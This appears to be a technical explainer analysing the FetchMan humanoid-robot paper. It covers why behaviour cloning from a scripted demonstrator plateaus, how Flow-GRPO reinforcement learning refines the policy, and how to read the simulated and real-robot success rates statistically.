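The 150,000 scenes make the robot cope with different starting positions and layouts, as Adrien wrote. Adrien also listed different targets, but the main policy's target was always a bowl. The bowls can differ in shape and size, though Rayyan and colleagues don't say how many models they used. They made a separate set of 350,000 demonstrations with many kinds of object for another version of the policy. In every demonstration, the robot walks to an object and picks it up, and it never puts an object down, opens a drawer or carries the bowl to another room.

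So the rooms in the data vary enormously, but little else does. The robot needs varied rooms in training because the real test has it fetch a bowl in a place it has never seen. But it is unclear whether the policy needed anywhere near 150,000 rooms. In a *MolmoB0T* experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up objects from 50,000 demonstrations, and spreading these over more houses had little effect on its success. One suggested explanation was that the pre-trained image encoder already handled unfamiliar backgrounds, which could also be true of FetchMan's encoder.

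The result may not carry over to a humanoid. An arm at a table doesn't have to find a way around the furniture, and its view of the room changes less. Shi and colleagues found that a G1 improved when they added places to its training data, but they tested no more than three, and the benefit may level off long before 150,000. FetchMan's own data can't resolve this because nearly every demonstration comes with a new house. A larger training set therefore has both more demonstrations and more rooms, and any improvement could come from either.

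## Why copying more demonstrations stops helping

Rayyan and colleagues trained policies to copy the demonstrator, using sets of demonstrations of different sizes. With 5,000 demonstrations, the policy fetched the bowl in 40% of simulated trials. With 50,000 it succeeded in 67%, and with 150,000 the figure was still 67%, even though the added demonstrations included new rooms. Generating the extra 100,000 took little more than a day on one graphics card, so the team could simply have made more if more data had kept improving the policy.

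Each figure comes from the same 100 starting positions, none of them used in training, and has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 demonstrations added 27 points. If every tenfold increase added 27 points, the threefold increase to 150,000 would have added about 13 (27 × log₁₀ 3), and the last policy would have reached 80%. It fell 13 points short of that, but the shortfall has a standard error of nearly nine points if the three measurements are independent. So the curve has probably flattened, though a gain of a few points from the last 100,000 demonstrations could easily have gone unnoticed.

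### The phase that the policy can't see

Rayyan and colleagues trace the plateau to the demonstrator, whose commands depend on a phase index, a counter that records the current phase. In the walking phase, it sends a walking velocity and holds the arm still. When the robot arrives at the grasp standoff, the counter advances, and the next command stops the legs and extends the arm. The commands change completely within a tenth of a second, while the robot moves only a few centimetres and the camera images hardly change.

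The policy has to infer the phase from the images and body readings of a single moment. This is easy when the robot is in the middle of the room or its arm is already well extended. It is hard around the switch from walking to reaching, because the bowl looks about the same size just before and just after, and the arm is still in its walking posture. The training data therefore contain nearly identical observations with different commands, to keep walking in some episodes and to start reaching in others.

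How often this happens depends on how much the standoff varies. If the demonstrator always stopped half a metre from the bowl, the policy could learn to recognise that distance and switch from walking to reaching there. Rayyan and colleagues don't say how the demonstrator chooses its standoff, but it has to stand somewhere free of furniture, so it presumably stops closer to the bowl in some rooms than in others. The same view would then be followed by reaching in one episode and by another step in the next.

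A policy that copies such data as well as possible learns a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \sum_k p(k \mid o)\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid o, k)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $a$ the command and $k$ the phase. $p(k \mid o)$ is the share of training moments with observation $o$ in which the demonstrator was in phase $k$, and $\pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid o, k)$ is how often it issued command $a$ in those moments. If the demonstrator was still walking in 80% of the moments with observation $o$ and already reaching in 20%, the perfect copy keeps walking 80% of the time when it observes $o$ and reaches the other 20%.

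Flow matching doesn't solve this. Either grasp works when the policy chooses between the left and right side of the rim, but near the standoff, only one of the two commands, walk or reach, is right for the room the robot is in. Flow matching stops the policy from blending them, but the policy still sometimes picks the wrong one.

More data from the same demonstrator doesn't solve it either. Suppose the demonstrator reaches in 20% of the moments that look like $o$. With 100 such moments in the training data, the estimate of that share is uncertain by about four percentage points, and with 10,000 it is uncertain by 0.4. However precise the estimate, the policy still can't determine whether the present case is one where the demonstrator would reach.

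Small chances of reaching too early add up over an approach. In a hypothetical case where the policy makes three predictions in the ambiguous stretch before the standoff, each with a 20% chance of reaching too early, about 49% of approaches would include an early reach (1 − 0.8³). An early reach is also hard to reverse, because once the arm is out, the next observation looks like the reaching phase and the policy keeps reaching.

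The cloned policy does fail this way, reaching from too far away and missing the bowl. That fits the explanation, but a policy that judged distance poorly would make the same mistake. Rayyan and colleagues also don't count how many failures look like this.

### The imitation gap and covariate shift

The *imitation gap* is the performance lost when a learner copies a demonstrator who acts on information the learner doesn't have. Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) that a learner that copies such a demonstrator perfectly ends up with the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over everything the learner can't see. The mixture over phases is an example. They proved this for a learner that can represent any behaviour its observations allow, so a bigger network wouldn't help.

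They illustrate the gap with a corridor. The learner starts in the middle, the goal is at one end, and the demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only one square in each direction. The demonstrator goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half, so the learner copies it by stepping left or right at random. If the corridor extends ten squares each way, this random walk takes 81 steps on average before the learner sees an end. Keeping to one direction would take nine, and the learner could turn round if the goal wasn't there. But the demonstrator never has to turn round, so its demonstrations contain no example of this search strategy. The equivalent for FetchMan would be to take another step when in doubt.

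Weihs and colleagues also found this gap when they trained learners in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Copying worked almost perfectly when the demonstrator saw exactly as far as the learner, but much worse when the demonstrator saw even slightly farther.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested this on a harder task, self-driving, in *LEAD*. Their learner copied a scripted expert driver in a simulator, whose decisions relied on the exact speeds of other vehicles and on hazards that the learner's cameras couldn't see. They rewrote the script so that it ignored road users outside the learner's view, braked for nearby hazards without relying on exact speeds, and slowed down at night and in heavy rain. On routes of about two kilometres, the expert scored 73 points both before and after the changes, but a learner trained on the same amount of its data improved from 22.5 points to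 34.1. On routes of about 150 metres, where the learner already scored 83.6, it gained only 1.4 points.

Hidden information can greatly reduce a learner's performance, but removing much of it closed less than a quarter of the gap between the learner and the expert on the long routes. Later changes to the network, the sensors and the dataset raised the learner's score to 62. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall largely to compounding errors, which have a different cause from the errors due to hidden information.

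That cause is *covariate shift*, in which the learner's own mistakes take it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. If the cloned policy drifts a little to the left while walking, the next image shows the bowl from an angle missing from the demonstrations, so the next command is likely to be worse, and the robot drifts further. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the demonstrator visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. A fetch takes about 20 prediction cycles, so an error rate of 1% would mean 0.2 mistakes per fetch if errors didn't compound, and up to four in the worst case.

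Covariate shift can make a learner fail even when it sees exactly what the demonstrator sees. Better copying reduces this shift, because a learner that makes no errors stays in situations the demonstrations cover. Better copying does not remove the imitation gap. The random command errors in FetchMan's data give some protection against covariate shift, but they do not reveal the phase to the learner.

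Rayyan and colleagues say that both problems can limit a cloned policy, and that behaviour cloning doesn't train for success at the task. They attribute the plateau to the hidden phase, but the scaling result doesn't show which cause is responsible, because each could keep a cloned policy at 67%.

### Why they didn't ask the demonstrator to correct the policy

The standard remedy for covariate shift is *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. Then the learner runs the task itself, and the demonstrator labels every situation the learner reached with the command the demonstrator would have given there. These examples are added to the dataset, a new policy is trained on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The dataset comes to include the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

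FetchMan's demonstrator is a program, so it can label millions of situations in simulation, but Rayyan and colleagues object that its labels would still depend on the phase. If the policy has stretched the arm out too early and the robot is still a step short, the demonstrator's label depends on whether its counter is set to walking or reaching. The counter isn't an input to the policy, so the new labels would conflict with one another just as the old ones do.

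The guarantee for DAgger supports this. Under its assumptions, the learner's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about

$$u\,T\,\epsilon_N$$

plus a constant. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error that the best available policy would make on the situations collected. When $u$ is small, the cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, which is the benefit of DAgger. But if the same observation comes with two different labels, even the best policy gets some of them wrong, so $\epsilon_N$ can't fall to zero however long the process runs.

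Weihs and colleagues built a task that isolates this weakness. A learner chooses among several doors. One needs a code, which the learner would have to discover by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. The others open freely. One of these gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and the good one changes every time. The demonstrator knows which door is good and goes straight to it. A learner that copies the demonstrator picks a free door at random, for an average reward of −2/3 when there are four doors in total. In their experiments, methods that only imitate, including DAgger, scored −0.59. Their own method, which copies the demonstrator where the learner can predict its action and otherwise learns from reward, scored 1.

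In FetchMan's task, part of the problem also comes from covariate shift, and DAgger might still have helped with that part. In *VIRAL*, which used the same model of robot, the demonstrator was a trained network that received the current stage of the task, while the learner used camera images and body readings and didn't receive the stage. A learner that copied only the demonstrator's runs couldn't correct its own mistakes, and did poorly in a second simulator and on the real robot. It succeeded substantially more often when half of the runs were its own, labelled by the demonstrator. Rayyan and colleagues give a good reason why DAgger can't close the imitation gap, but they didn't test how much it would still have improved the policy.

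### How well the explanation holds up

The next stage of training supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 83% with the same network and the same single-moment observations, so the 67% limit was not due to the network's size or its observations.

Other numbers fit this explanation less well. If the switch from walking to reaching caused most failures, the cloned policy should do very well when it starts at the standoff, with no walk to do. It succeeded in only 75% of those trials. Assuming that it grasps equally well from wherever it stops by itself, it gets through the walk and the switch in about 89% of full fetches (67 divided by 75). With three ambiguous predictions per approach, the chance of error on each would be about 4%, far below the 20% in the invented example. Some of the failures at the standoff may come from later phase changes that are also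 hidden, for example when the gripper closes too soon. But Rayyan and colleagues present the switch from walking to reaching as the main difficulty, and on these figures it accounts for a minority of the failures.

The level of the plateau depends on more than the demonstrator. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced the image encoder with SigLIP, another pre-trained encoder, the cloned policy's success in simulation fell from 67% to 42%. It was 45% with absolute joint targets instead of delta actions. The hidden phase was the same in all three cases. If a worse encoder can lower success by 25 points, a better one might raise it, and so might longer training on the largest dataset.

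Rayyan and colleagues say the plateau is below the demonstrator's performance, but they don't report how often the demonstrator succeeds. Such scripts can fail often. In *MolmoB0T*, the planner and demonstrator together succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts to pick up objects with a fixed arm, but in only about 25% of attempts to open drawers and cabinets with a wheeled robot. The recordings don't show these failures because the program discards them. If FetchMan's demonstrator could solve only 80 of the 100 test starts, a clone that succeeded 67% of the time would be a fairly good copy.

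The results also don't show the shape of the curve, since Rayyan and colleagues report only three dataset sizes. Gains from more data in other projects are inconclusive. *DemoHLM* (2025) also trained a G1 on simulated demonstrations and found substantial gains from adding more, and the robot arm in *MolmoB0T* improved between 10,000 and 50,000 demonstrations. FetchMan improved over much the same range before it levelled off.

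The most direct test would be to add a short history to the policy's input. If the history showed that the arm had started moving half a second ago, that would indicate that the reaching phase had begun. It would help less with timing the switch from walking to reaching, because the history before the switch looks like walking whether or not the robot is close enough to the object.

*MolmoB0T* includes such a comparison. Its demonstrator also works in phases, and its policies received zero, one or two past frames, spaced about half a second apart. Averaged over seven sets of simulated tasks, success was 61.6% with no past frames, 64.1% with one and 62.4% with two. The small gain may not come from the history, because the policies with past frames trained for 50,000 extra steps. When the single-frame policy got the same extra training, it succeeded in 83.3% of 30 real trials, compared with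 90.0% for one past frame and 76.7% for two. The margins of error overlap. If hidden phases were a serious problem for that arm, one past frame should have helped more. This result may not apply to a walking robot, though, because the arm has a fixed base and never has to decide when to stop walking.

*VIRAL* is a closer match, because its robot walks between tables and its learner has to work out which stage of the task it is in. Learners that saw a history consistently did better than one that saw a single moment, and longer histories helped further. This is the best available evidence that FetchMan's policy does worse without memory, although the history may also have helped in other ways, such as by showing how fast the robot was moving.

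### What it would cost to fix

Rayyan and colleagues acknowledge that a short history would probably let the policy partly recover the phase, but processing the extra image tokens would have taken more compute than they had. Other versions of the experiment would need less. *MolmoB0T* added history to a policy that had already finished training on single frames, so only the later training had to process the extra tokens. FetchMan could also have kept the single pair of images and added only past body readings, which take one token per moment instead of 673. These readings would show whether the arm had begun to move.

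Rayyan and colleagues accept that they could raise the ceiling by rewriting the demonstrator so that its phases blend smoothly and the switch happens at a distance the policy can recognise. They decided against it because the demonstrator would need retuning by hand for every new task, and avoiding such work is the reason for using simulation. Reinforcement learning needs only a check on whether the robot has fetched the object. They therefore treat the ceiling as intrinsic to any fixed scripted demonstrator.

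The driving experiment supports their point about the effort required, since Nguyen and colleagues say that their changes needed tuning specific to driving. It also suggests that "intrinsic" is too strong. The improved expert was still a fixed script, yet a learner that copied it scored 50% higher on the long routes than one that copied the original.

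## How reinforcement learning on a single success signal improves the policy

Rayyan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to continue training the policy cloned from 150,000 demonstrations. Its success rate in simulated fetches rose from 67% to 83%. The only new information was the reward for each attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, since they added no demonstrations and didn't change the demonstrator. This is called a *sparse reward* because it gives nothing for getting close.

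FetchMan uses Flow-GRPO, a method from image generation. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model to follow instructions such as how many objects to draw. The method adapts GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for training language models in mathematics. Before FetchMan, DoorMan had used GRPO to train a humanoid robot to open doors.

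### Why flow matching makes reinforcement learning harder

Most reinforcement learning for robots uses *policy-gradient* methods. After each attempt, they adjust the probability of every command the robot issued. For a command $a$ issued after observation $o$, the network's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where $\hat{A}$, the *advantage*, measures how much better or worse than expected the attempt went. The training program therefore needs the probability of the command, and has to know how that probability changes with the parameters.

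Many policies supply this directly, because their networks output the centre and width of a bell curve for each command. FetchMan's network outputs a velocity, which moves random noise towards a chunk of commands. The finished chunk does have a probability density, but to compute it the program would have to track how the flow stretches and squeezes the space of possible chunks on the way:

$$\log p(A^1) = \log p(A^0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v_\theta \, d\tau$$

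The term $\nabla\cdot v_\theta$ is the sum of 240 derivatives, one for each number in the chunk, and the program would have to compute it all along the path. Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, consider this calculation too computationally demanding for reinforcement learning. It is also inaccurate when the policy takes only a few steps from noise to commands, according to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*.

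Reinforcement learning also needs the policy to try different actions. In ordinary flow matching, only the starting noise is random, and it determines every later step. Liu and colleagues found that training was much slower with little randomness.

### Adding noise to every step

Flow-GRPO solves both problems by adding fresh noise at each step. Instead of moving to one definite next value, the policy draws that value from a bell curve:

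$$A^{\tau+\delta} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(A^{\tau} + \delta\,\hat{v}_\theta,\; \sigma_\tau^2\,\delta\right), \qquad \sigma_\tau = \eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}}$$

The first entry in the brackets is the centre of the curve and the second is its variance. The constant $\eta$ sets the overall noise level, and the square root makes the noise shrink as the chunk forms. At $\tau = 0$ the formula gives infinite noise, so a program has to treat the first step differently. Rayyan and colleagues don't say how theirs does this or give the value of $\eta$.

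Added noise on its own would spread the finished chunks too widely. Liu and colleagues derived a correction that pushes the samples back towards likelier values at the same rate as the noise spreads them out. Their time variable runs from commands to noise, the opposite of FetchMan's. With the direction reversed, the corrected velocity is

$$\hat{v}_\theta = v_\theta - \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{2(1-\tau)}\left(A^{\tau} - \tau\, v_\theta\right)$$

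The expression in the last brackets is the network's estimate of the noise the chunk started from. Each step therefore removes a little of the old noise and adds some new noise, which is how *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) writes it. Rayyan and colleagues print $\hat{v}_\theta$ without defining the hat. Presumably they mean the corrected velocity, because they say the policy's final distribution stays the same, which wouldn't be true with the plain velocity.

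The number in the earlier example starts at −1.10 and should reach 0.30. Halfway there, it stands at −0.40, and an ordinary step of 0.1 adds 0.14. With $\eta = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration, the correction adds another 0.03, so the bell curve for the next value is centred on −0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the policy draws −0.10, the attempt succeeds, and training then shifts the centre to −0.20, the same draw becomes about 15% more probable. The program can calculate this change from the formula for a bell curve, and it does so for all 240 numbers together.

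The correction is exact only for infinitely small steps. In Liu and colleagues' tests, images made with 40 noisy steps looked the same as images made without added noise, but with ten steps the colours drifted and fine detail blurred. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a robot policy succeeded in 65.2% of trials without added noise, 56.0% at a noise level of 0.5 and 46.6% at 0.8. But the noise also gave the policy more to learn from. After 100 rounds of training at a noise level of 0.8, its success rate without noise was 98.1%, compared with 73.1% after training at 0.2.

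Yi and colleagues object that methods of this kind compute the probability of only one of the many noisy paths that could have produced a chunk. They also object that every noisy step counts as a separate decision. If FetchMan used ten steps per chunk, a fetch of 20 chunks would involve 200 decisions but only one reward. Their own method uses the change in the flow-matching error instead of probabilities. On five simulated manipulation tasks, it learned faster than two noise-based methods. Rayyan and colleagues didn't compare Flow-GRPO with any alternative, so it may not be the best choice for FetchMan.

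### One update from 256 attempts

Each update starts with 32 tasks, each consisting of one room, one bowl and one starting position for the robot. The policy attempts every task eight times, for 256 attempts in all. The eight attempts at a task start from the same state and differ only in the noise the policy draws.

GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

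Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's eight rewards. Suppose three attempts succeed. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failure has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. (This divides by eight when computing the variance, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

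| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or failure counts for a lot. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives lopsided groups more influence, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A group with one success carries 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

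If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group doesn't show which commands were better. The program drops these groups, so only groups with both successes and failures change the policy.

Every command in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the robot takes a pointless detour and then lifts the bowl, training reinforces the detour along with the grasp. This averages out over many attempts, because detours also occur in failures, but learning is slower than if the program could identify which command mattered.

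The program then adjusts the network, but only by a limited amount per update. For each noisy step it computes the ratio $r$ of the step's probability under the new network to its probability under the old one, and maximises

$$\min\!\left(r\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

With $c = 0.2$, for example, a step from a successful attempt stops influencing the update once it has become 20% more probable. This keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the policy drastically. But if a step from a failed attempt has become ten times as probable, the formula leaves $r\hat{A}$ unclipped, and this large negative number could dominate the update. Rayyan and colleagues therefore cap it too, which they call dual clipping.

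FetchMan also corrects for the length of each attempt. A successful attempt ends when the robot lifts the bowl, but a failed one continues until time runs out. If a success took 20 predictions and a failure took 50, the failure would contribute two and a half times as many terms to the update. FetchMan multiplies each attempt's terms by the average attempt length divided by that attempt's length, so all attempts count equally.

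In language models, normalising by length gives a long wrong answer a weaker penalty per word than a short one, which can teach a model to give longer answers when it is wrong. *OR Else* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias towards longer answers. FetchMan should largely avoid this problem because its failures all run to the time limit. Among successes, the normalisation gives each command in a quick fetch more weight than each command in a slow one, so it may slightly favour speed.

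### What the reward leaves out

The reward needs no tuning for each room, and it measures the same thing as the final test. But as Rayyan and colleagues describe it, it doesn't penalise the robot for knocking over a glass on the way to the bowl or for jerking its arm. In one of their benchmarks, Chen and colleagues added a small reward for gripping the object, partly to discourage the robot from throwing it. FetchMan's training also does nothing to keep the policy close to the demonstrator's style. Flow-GRPO has an optional penalty for moving away from the original policy, but Rayyan and colleagues set it to zero for the bowl policy.

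Liu and colleagues needed that penalty because without it, their image model still scored well on the task but produced worse or less varied images. This risk is smaller for FetchMan because its reward measures the actual goal, whereas an object-counting score measures only part of what makes a good picture. The policy could still learn to exploit a quirk of the simulated contacts, and only tests on a real robot would reveal that.

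### Why the eight attempts start from the same state

Some rooms are much easier than others, so a robot that succeeds with a bowl on an open table and fails with one in a cramped corner may not have chosen better commands the first time. Comparing eight attempts from one start removes this problem, because the room, the bowl and the lighting are the same in each.

A simulator can start eight attempts from the same state by saving that state and loading it eight times. With a real robot, somebody would have to return the robot, the bowl and anything it had bumped into to the same positions after each attempt, and a difference of a centimetre could decide whether the next grasp worked. Rayyan and colleagues say that identical restarts take essentially no effort in simulation and are infeasible in the real world. The attempts still take computing time, and because each start is used for eight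 of them, an update covers 32 starts instead of 256.

The usual alternative is to train a second network, a *critic*, to predict how well the policy will do from each situation, and compare the result with that prediction. With a critic, attempts don't have to start from identical conditions. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard method of this type, did better than GRPO when Chen and colleagues compared them on simulated tasks with a robot arm. Their weaker model improved from 57.6% to 90.0% with GRPO and to 96.0% with PPO. The stronger one improved from 77.1% to 91.5% with GRPO and to 97.9% with PPO. GRPO is simpler, but FetchMan might have exceeded 83% with a critic.

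### What improved in simulation

Rayyan and colleagues tested the policy before and after reinforcement learning on FetchMan-Bench, a simulated benchmark they released with the method. Each test had 100 trials.

| Test | FetchMan-BC | FetchMan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fetch (loco-manipulation) | 67% | 83% | +16 points |
| Grasp from the standoff (manipulation) | 75% | 79% | +4 points |

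If the trials are independent, both gains have a standard error of about six points. The gain on the whole fetch is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on the grasp could easily be.

This pattern is expected if the cloned policy's main weakness is the hidden switch from walking to reaching. Trials that start at the standoff skip the switch, so fixing the switch would improve only the whole fetch. On the real robot, too, the whole fetch improved more than the grasp.

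Reinforcement learning can fix the switch from walking to reaching even though the policy still can't see the phase. The policy now only has to fetch the bowl, not match the demonstrator's timing. Near the standoff, taking an extra step when the robot could already have reached loses a second or so, while reaching a step too soon misses the bowl. Among eight attempts from the same start, the successful ones will therefore tend to be those that keep walking a little longer, and training makes walking more probable when the robot has similar views. Rayyan and colleagues show this for one fixed start, where the refined policy walks on until the bowl is within reach.

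The whole fetch gained 12 points more than the grasp did, but this is weaker evidence for this account than it looks, because the difference has a standard error of more than eight points. Covariate shift could also explain the larger gain. Reinforcement learning trains the policy in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to recover from them. This could help more on the whole fetch, because small mistakes have more time to build up over a long walk than during a short grasp.

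It is also odd that the grasp hardly improved, since the refined policy still fails about one grasp in five from the standoff. Rayyan and colleagues regard the grasp as already well cloned. Chen and colleagues trained a robot policy on 16,384 demonstrations from a motion planner, a source much like FetchMan's script. Reinforcement learning then raised the policy's success at picking up and putting down objects from 40.1% to 90.9%. The task involved no walking, so reinforcement learning can greatly improve manipulation.

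After refinement, the whole fetch scores higher than the grasp alone, 83% against 79%, but the gap is within the margin of error. If the gap is real, the most likely reason is that the refined policy chooses where to stop in the whole fetch, so some of the improvement in grasping would show up only there. Rayyan and colleagues don't say whether reinforcement learning included any starts at the standoff. If it didn't, the policy had no practice with the positions used in the grasp-only test.

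### Choosing the best checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved during training. Rayyan and colleagues tested checkpoints on their 100 fixed starts and reported the best result. Using the same starts to choose a checkpoint and to score it tends to make the score too high. Suppose ten checkpoints each had a true success rate of 80%, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest of the ten scores would be about 86% on average. The real effect should be smaller, because all checkpoints face the same starts and those saved close together in training behave alike. Keeping a second set of starts for a single final test would have avoided the problem.

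Checkpoint selection is unlikely to explain much of the 16-point gain. Rayyan and colleagues choose the cloned policy's checkpoint by the same rule, so its 67% may be inflated as well. In a refinement run that didn't work, the best checkpoint was only two points above the starting point, which gives a rough idea of how much selection adds.

### Why refinement failed from a weaker start

That run began with the policy cloned from 5,000 demonstrations, which succeeded in 40% of fetches. Rayyan and colleagues used the same settings and number of updates as for the stronger policy. The success rate fluctuated around 40%, peaked at 42% and showed no clear upward trend.

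The FetchMan paper's explanation is that a weak policy produces mostly groups in which all eight attempts fail. The program drops those groups, which leaves little to learn from. Other research supports the general idea. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO did not reliably improve a maze-solving policy that rarely succeeded at first. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four methods all failed on a task that a language model never solved, but all worked on an easier version where the model's success rate began at about 20%.

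But a 40% success rate is high enough to start from by that standard. If the policy had a 40% chance from every start, all eight attempts would fail in 1.7% of groups (0.6⁸) and all eight would succeed in 0.07% (0.4⁸). The other 98%, or about 31 of the 32 groups, would be mixed. If the stronger policy had a 67% chance from every start, about 96% of its groups would be mixed.

The explanation therefore works only if success is concentrated in certain starts. For more than half of all groups to fail entirely while the average stays at 40%, the policy would have to fail almost every time from roughly half of the starts and succeed more than 80% of the time from the rest. A slightly less extreme split, with a 2% chance of success from half of the starts and 78% from the other half, isn't enough, because about 16 of the 32 groups would still be mixed.

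Such a split is possible because a policy that has seen only 5,000 demonstrations may misjudge where the bowl is in certain kinds of room. It would then make the same mistake in all eight attempts, whatever noise it sampled. Success rates can also vary a lot between tasks. The robot policies in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) succeeded on the first try 84% of the time at one task and 2% of the time at another. But even on the 2% task, 32 tries produced at least one success half of the time.

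The explanation could also hold if the training noise made the weak policy succeed much less than 40% of the time. Rayyan and colleagues don't say whether they measured the 40% with the noise on or off, and practice varies. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, keeps the noise on in all its tests. The noise can make a large difference. Yi and colleagues had a policy that succeeded more than 70% of the time when it started each action from zero noise, but only about 10% of the time with random starting noise, as in training. Noise-based refinement, which adds still more randomness, failed when it started from that policy, but worked on the same task from a policy that succeeded 64% of the time with random starting noise. If FetchMan's weak policy succeeded only 5% of the time during training, about two thirds of its groups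 would fail entirely even if all starts were equally hard.

A starting success rate near 40% doesn't by itself prevent refinement. One of Chen and colleagues' policies began at 43.9% on a set of long tasks, and GRPO with added noise raised it to 77.6%. FetchMan's policy for many kinds of object also began near 40% and improved, though with twice as many groups per update. Something else about the 5,000-demonstration policy must have mattered, or the result may have been bad luck, since Rayyan and colleagues report only one such run.

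The program has to identify the uniform groups in order to drop them, so counting them would be an easy way to check the paper's explanation. FetchMan doesn't report how many there were in either run.

FetchMan concludes that reinforcement learning can't replace large-scale imitation. The two runs support this by showing that 5,000 demonstrations were too few with these settings, but they don't show how many would have been enough. The policy cloned from 50,000 demonstrations would have been a useful third starting point, because it had the same 67% success rate as the one cloned from 150,000. If reinforcement learning had also raised it to 83%, the last 100,000 demonstrations would have been unnecessary. If it had stalled, those demonstrations would have taught the policy something that the success rate after cloning didn't measure.

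## How well it works on a real robot

On a real G1, the policy that had only copied the demonstrator fetched the bowl in 17 of 30 trials, and the policy refined by reinforcement learning fetched it in 22 of 30.

### What zero-shot transfer means here

*Zero-shot transfer* means that the policy runs on the real robot with exactly the parameters it learned in simulation, without any real-world training data. Rayyan and colleagues also chose the checkpoint by its score in simulation. This choice may bias the simulated scores upward, but it doesn't bias the real results.

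The claim covers only data about the robot and its task. DINOv3, the image encoder, had already learned from a huge number of photographs, which is probably a large part of why the policy can interpret real camera images. The simulated G1 also has the same joints, gripper and cameras as the real one, apart from small random variations, and the same program moves the legs of both. A different humanoid, or a G1 with its head camera in a different position, would probably need new demonstrations and new training.

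Tests on the real robot may also have shaped the design. Rayyan and colleagues tried two other versions of the cloned policy on the robot, one with a different image encoder and one with a different kind of joint command, and both did badly. They don't say when they ran these tests. If the results led them to the final design, the method relied partly on real-robot tests, even though none of its training data came from the robot. Such testing is normal in engineering, but a laboratory that repeats the method with another robot may need similar trials to get it working.

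### The results and their margins of error

The paper gives percentages, and the counts below follow from them.

| Real test | FetchMan-BC | FetchMan |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fetch (loco-manipulation) | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Grasp from the standoff (manipulation) | 16 of 22 (72.7%) | 17 of 22 (77.2%) |

A success rate from 30 trials is imprecise. The Wilson interval is a standard way to compute which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result:

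$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 22 successes in 30 trials, the interval runs from about 56% to 86%, so the robot's long-run failure rate might be anywhere from about one in seven to almost half. For the cloned policy's 17 successes, the interval is about 39% to 73%, so the two intervals overlap.

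Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.567\times 0.433}{30}+\frac{0.733\times 0.267}{30}}\approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. The gain of about 17 points is therefore 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they call a difference established. Another way to look at it is to take the 39 successes from both policies and distribute them at random over the 60 trials. The refined policy would then get 22 or more of them about 14% of the time, even though the two policies were equally good.

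The real trials alone don't establish that reinforcement learning helped. But the gain in simulation was almost the same size, 16 points, and is much less likely to be due to chance. Since both results show a gain, the improvement probably carries over to the robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point gain from real trials alone, Rayyan and colleagues would have needed about 125 trials per policy. That is a lot of work with a humanoid, but other laboratories have run about as many with robot arms. *MolmoB0T*, for example, reports 120 real trials for each of five policies.

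The grasp results provide very little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. The refined policy succeeded in one more trial than the cloned one, and the standard error of the difference is 13 percentage points. Rayyan and colleagues describe the grasp as essentially unchanged, but a gain or loss of 15 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Both policies scored about ten points lower on the real robot than in simulation for the whole fetch, but only about two points lower for the grasp. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of this pattern. If it is real, it suggests that walking transfers less well than reaching, as Luo and colleagues found with their own controller. However, the real rooms were not copies of the simulated ones. They may have been harder, which could explain the drop, or easier, which could have hidden a larger one.

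### What is missing from the description of the trials

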